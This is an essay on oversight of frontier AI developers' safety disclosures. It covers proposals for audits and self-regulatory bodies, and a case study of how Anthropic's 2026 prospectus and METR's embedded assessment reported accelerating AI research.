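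Even now, auditors could check that the developer tested the version of the model it released, reported every trial and didn't stop a trial early when the results looked bad. They could also repeat a sample of the tests, much as financial auditors confirm a cash balance with the bank. An auditor could then state that the developer carried out and reported its tests honestly, without certifying that the model is safe.

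Government assessors could audit AI developers in place of private firms. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines an OpenAI proposal for federal law that includes annual audits. She notes that hardly any qualified auditors exist, and that a developer would choose and pay its own. She suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent. But the government has trouble keeping experts. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI*.

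### A FINRA for AI

That month, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organization that supervises stockbrokers under the SEC's oversight. Such bodies can investigate members, fine them and exclude them from the market (Cato Institute, 2026).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests a body funded mostly by the AI industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually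 write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

The mandatory stage would amount to approval, which Roosevelt rejected for securities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would start at that stage, with a federal agency able to block releases, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. The article, reprinted by Claims Journal (2026), describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC and give Wall Street and AI companies a role in setting safety standards. The funding, the tests and the SEC's exact role were still unclear, and President Trump had not reviewed the plan. Officials later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's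 *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Gadinis (2026) wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official.

FINRA is an odd model for making disclosures truthful, since it mainly polices brokers. In securities law, one private board writes the accounting standards, audit firms apply them, another board inspects the audit firms, and the SEC enforces the rules. A FINRA for AI would combine much of this work in one body that depends on the companies it tests.

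FINRA's record is also mixed. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, which found that at least 13 brokerages deserved FINRA's warning label for high-risk firms. FINRA had labeled none in the first year it could. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has complained that some large brokerages find fines cheaper than compliance. Dependence on members would probably be a worse problem for an AI body, because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while five developers sharing an AI body's costs equally would each provide a fifth of its budget.

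Gadinis prefers the model of the international accounting board. The accounting profession founded the board's predecessor in 1973 and controlled it until 2001, when pressure from the SEC led to a board of full-time members. They gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Gadinis wants similar independence from the White House, because a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 left the president in control of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. That control is a good reason to separate writing the standards from enforcing them. But the accounting profession took 28 years to get an independent board, and AI tests can become obsolete within months.

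### Government examiners first

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a different arrangement in its August 2026 paper *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Government examiners would do all the checking at first. Private verifiers would join only in areas where the government certifies that enough competent ones exist. For each type of risk, a developer would then face one examination by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. Eventually two verifiers, one of them chosen by the government, might do most of this work.

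Under ARI's proposal, verifiers may check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government may decide whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. The Illinois audit does not clearly separate these two questions. The government would supervise verifiers much as the accounting oversight board supervises auditors. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers might have some protection from lawsuits while the government was checking the same things, but would lose it once the public depended on their work.

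The proposal also replaces vague forecasts about faster research with measurements. Every quarter, developers would confidentially report how much computing power AI systems use for autonomous research and how much of that work humans review. They would report material changes within four business days. ARI says it adapted these requirements from the 10-Q and 8-K. The figures would be easier to audit than a claim that research is going faster, although the government would first have to define "autonomous" so that developers couldn't game it.

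### Boilerplate and silence

Lawyers have long warned that liability makes companies say less, or hide what matters among standard warnings. The growth of AI disclosure partly supports this. Connor and Huffman found that 55 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI in their 2019 annual reports and 444 did in 2024, by which time most of the discussion had moved from the business description to the risk factors. The count doesn't show whether the warnings were informative, but adding one takes little effort, and companies are seldom sued for including too many.

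Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. That is sensible advice for a client, but it leaves readers with less to check. SB 53 creates a similar incentive to be vague. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so promising to test "regularly" is safer than promising to test every month.

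Weaker liability would reduce this caution, but it would also make lying less risky. A better remedy is to require specific facts, such as the number of volunteers in a trial and their success rates, and to punish missing answers as well as false ones. It would also help to adopt ARI's distinction between lies and mistakes, under which developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements but not for errors they found and corrected in good faith, and never for a truthful disclosure alone.

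Lawsuits by investors are harder to deal with. A developer may tell officials less if it fears that investors will use its confidential reports against it in court. Barring investors from using those reports would encourage frankness, but it would also protect a company that behaved as Cruise allegedly did. A legislature could instead let investors use the reports only to show that the company had told the public something different. Developers could then be frank with officials at little legal risk, as long as their public statements were consistent with what they reported.

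## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus as a test

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic had to describe to investors how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and the amount kept changing while it drafted its prospectus. It first warned that it might not notice a speed-up in time. Fifteen days later, it announced that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic one. Between the two statements, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had worked inside the company for 11 weeks, so their report is a rare check on what a prospectus tells investors about a capability.

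### What Anthropic means by a doubling

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which its models improve. To meet the threshold this second way, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, and automated research, not just more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of it. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

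Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers have to work about ten times as fast to produce such a doubling. A model's capability depends on computing power and on better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the output through labor alone takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

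Ten is a rough guess because each step relies on an assumed relationship. However, Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar figure, about 12. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted report.

### What was already public

In May, months before the public filing, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large research speed-up short of full automation.

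By June, Anthropic was publishing figures that nobody had required it to disclose. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

The August Risk Report came closer to the threshold. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

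METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than 2" is accurate, but it misleads readers about how close the company was to 2. In a securities filing, investors might have called it a half-truth. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

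### Three versions of a warning

Anthropic filed its public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. It devoted 90 pages to risk and acknowledged that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). On research, the company cautioned that "we may not identify" a significant speed-up in its work except in hindsight.

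Zinner reports that the wording changed in the first amendment, dated November 2. In it, the company admitted that it had "in the past not identified" a speed-up of this kind while it was happening, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On November 9, the company wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in its second amendment that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not based this decision on observations of current models, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

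The two statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But a safety researcher who read only the system card would have missed the second statement, which is more important.

A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19, nine days after the threshold announcement.

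### What METR found

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

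During the assessment, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement for embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat METR's analysis, and Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

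The main measurement compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Method | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same data with other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
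| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The lower figure of 1.4 might mean Anthropic understated its models' earlier results, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The overall judgment covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Suppose the pace doubled from 1 to 2. Without AI, it would have reached only 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

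This helps explain why well-informed people could disagree about the threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic compares its current pace of progress with both the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much and the pace it would now expect without AI. METR's estimates are close to a doubling on the first comparison but seem to fall short of one on the second. Cotra reads the policy as requiring that the earlier pace has doubled and that automated research plausibly explains the doubling, and concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

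### The pressure to keep a prospectus current

Section 11 liability applies to a registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so Anthropic had until then to correct anything outdated.

The November 2 change looks like a response to this kind of liability. The federal appeals court that covers California has let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing something as a mere risk when it had allegedly already happened. Without the added admission, the warning that "we may not identify" an acceleration would have been open to the same claim, because Anthropic had already failed to identify one.

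The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy gave the lawyers something definite to update. Without it, the company could have written that AI was making its researchers more productive, and that sentence would have stayed true all autumn. Securities law gave the company a strong reason to disclose a crossing of the threshold before buyers paid.

That reason is weaker now that the offering is over. Form 8-K has no item for reaching a capability threshold. If Anthropic made another such determination in January, securities law might let it wait to disclose it until the annual report, due at the end of March, unless the company or its insiders were trading shares or an earlier statement had become misleading.

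### Why investors wanted this fact

A speed-up in research affects Anthropic's revenue as well as public safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. An investor would want to know how that plan is going. Meeting the threshold also brings costs, because Anthropic plans to respond by recording critical development work, monitoring insiders (including its AI systems) and doing more security research.

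But Anthropic's decision to include the fact doesn't prove that it was material. A cautious lawyer would have included it anyway, since one more paragraph adds almost nothing to 90 pages of risks. Much of the information was also public already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points to a September system card in which Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's estimate was national news on November 5, when Scripps News carried an Associated Press report on it in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The second amendment added the company's own assessment. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading, so we can't use their price to judge how much that assessment mattered.

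This was therefore an easy case for the investor test. We can infer little from it about how the test would treat a finding that a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, which might alarm officials but hardly affect sales. SpaceX would also be a harder case, because its lawyers could more easily argue that a doubling in the pace of research at xAI is immaterial to such a large and varied company.

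### Expecting instead of observing

Anthropic's "we expect" came from its safety policy, not from the safe harbor for forecasts, which doesn't cover initial public offerings. The wording also makes sense for safety. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which show a speed-up only after the faster research has taken place, so a company that waited for them would take precautions too late.

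An expectation is also hard for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Even if the next models disappoint, the company may have sincerely held the expectation. Under the Omnicare decision, buyers could sue if Anthropic had left out facts that undercut the basis for its opinion, but they would have to find those facts first.

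Anthropic also had reasons to understate the speed-up to safety officials and to overstate it to investors, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone which way it might be biased.

### The missing forecasts

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

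The reason is plausible, because competitors could use what METR saw to decide where to spend their own money. METR saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning (two stages of building a model), the computing power Anthropic used in each area, and forecasts for a future model. The public learned the pace of progress, which may make competitors hurry but doesn't show them how to catch up.

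The redactions also removed "forecasts of metrics for future models", according to Zinner. Five days later, Anthropic cited its expectations of future models as a reason for declaring the threshold met. Readers of both documents can therefore see the conclusion but not an important part of its basis. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

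METR's readers can at least see that something is missing, whereas a prospectus does not mark the facts a company chose to leave out. An investor who read only the second amendment would not learn that an evaluator had examined a version of these forecasts. SEC staff can privately ask a company to support a claim in its prospectus, but they would be checking whether the claim misled investors. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let people concerned with the public interest see the evidence.

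### Did securities law cause the disclosure?

The strongest evidence that it did is that Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12. The wording also became more candid with each amendment, as one would expect from a company facing liability for the final version.

The timing also fits other explanations. METR's staff finished their work on October 29, four days before the first amendment, and Anthropic knew their report was coming. SEC staff may also have asked for changes. The SEC normally publishes its staff's comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, so readers may be able to check from about mid-December whether the staff raised the subject.

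Anthropic would probably have made the news public eventually under its safety policy. The company had been publishing Risk Reports since February and had invited METR in before filing publicly. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, it promised to publish more soon on the overall trend. Securities law most likely affected when, where and in what words the news was disclosed, while the policy is why there was a determination to disclose at all. Because Anthropic's safety commitments are unusual, its case can't show what a developer without them would have told its investors.

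Securities law may even have kept Anthropic from publishing the news elsewhere. The rules restrict what a company preparing to sell shares for the first time can publish outside its prospectus, and the usual allowance for routine business news doesn't cover forecasts. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft in a notice that gave no price or number of shares and stated that it was not an offer. Given that caution, its lawyers might well have advised against a blog post about expected breakthroughs.

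### Costs to shareholders and costs to everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business scholar at Tufts University, complains that Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors cover costs to shareholders but not harm to others. He proposes a "Public Risk Statement" to fill the gap. His description is fair. A company can write at length about lawsuits, regulation and lost customers after an AI disaster without estimating how many people the disaster would hurt.

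Mowshowitz objects to the prospectus's tone. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling its models as an ordinary business difficulty, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to accept costs for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. Tone is partly a matter of judgment, and Mowshowitz, who has long believed that AI could kill everyone, would probably find most prospectuses too calm. But the law does little about emphasis, so a company that mentions a danger once in plain words has mostly protected itself, even if the surrounding pages make the danger seem remote.

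The obvious defense is that a prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares. They need to know what could happen to their money, and the document already takes hours to read. A fuller account of the danger to everyone else would belong in a Risk Report, where a safety researcher would look for it. Anthropic also had to state on the cover of the Form S-1 that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so nobody should mistake it for an official finding that the company is safe.

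This defense is weaker for Anthropic than for most companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and the public benefit named in its charter. An investor therefore has some reason to ask what its products could do to outsiders, because the answer may limit how far the company can pursue profit. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so the people Chakravorti is worried about can't sue unless they own that much stock.
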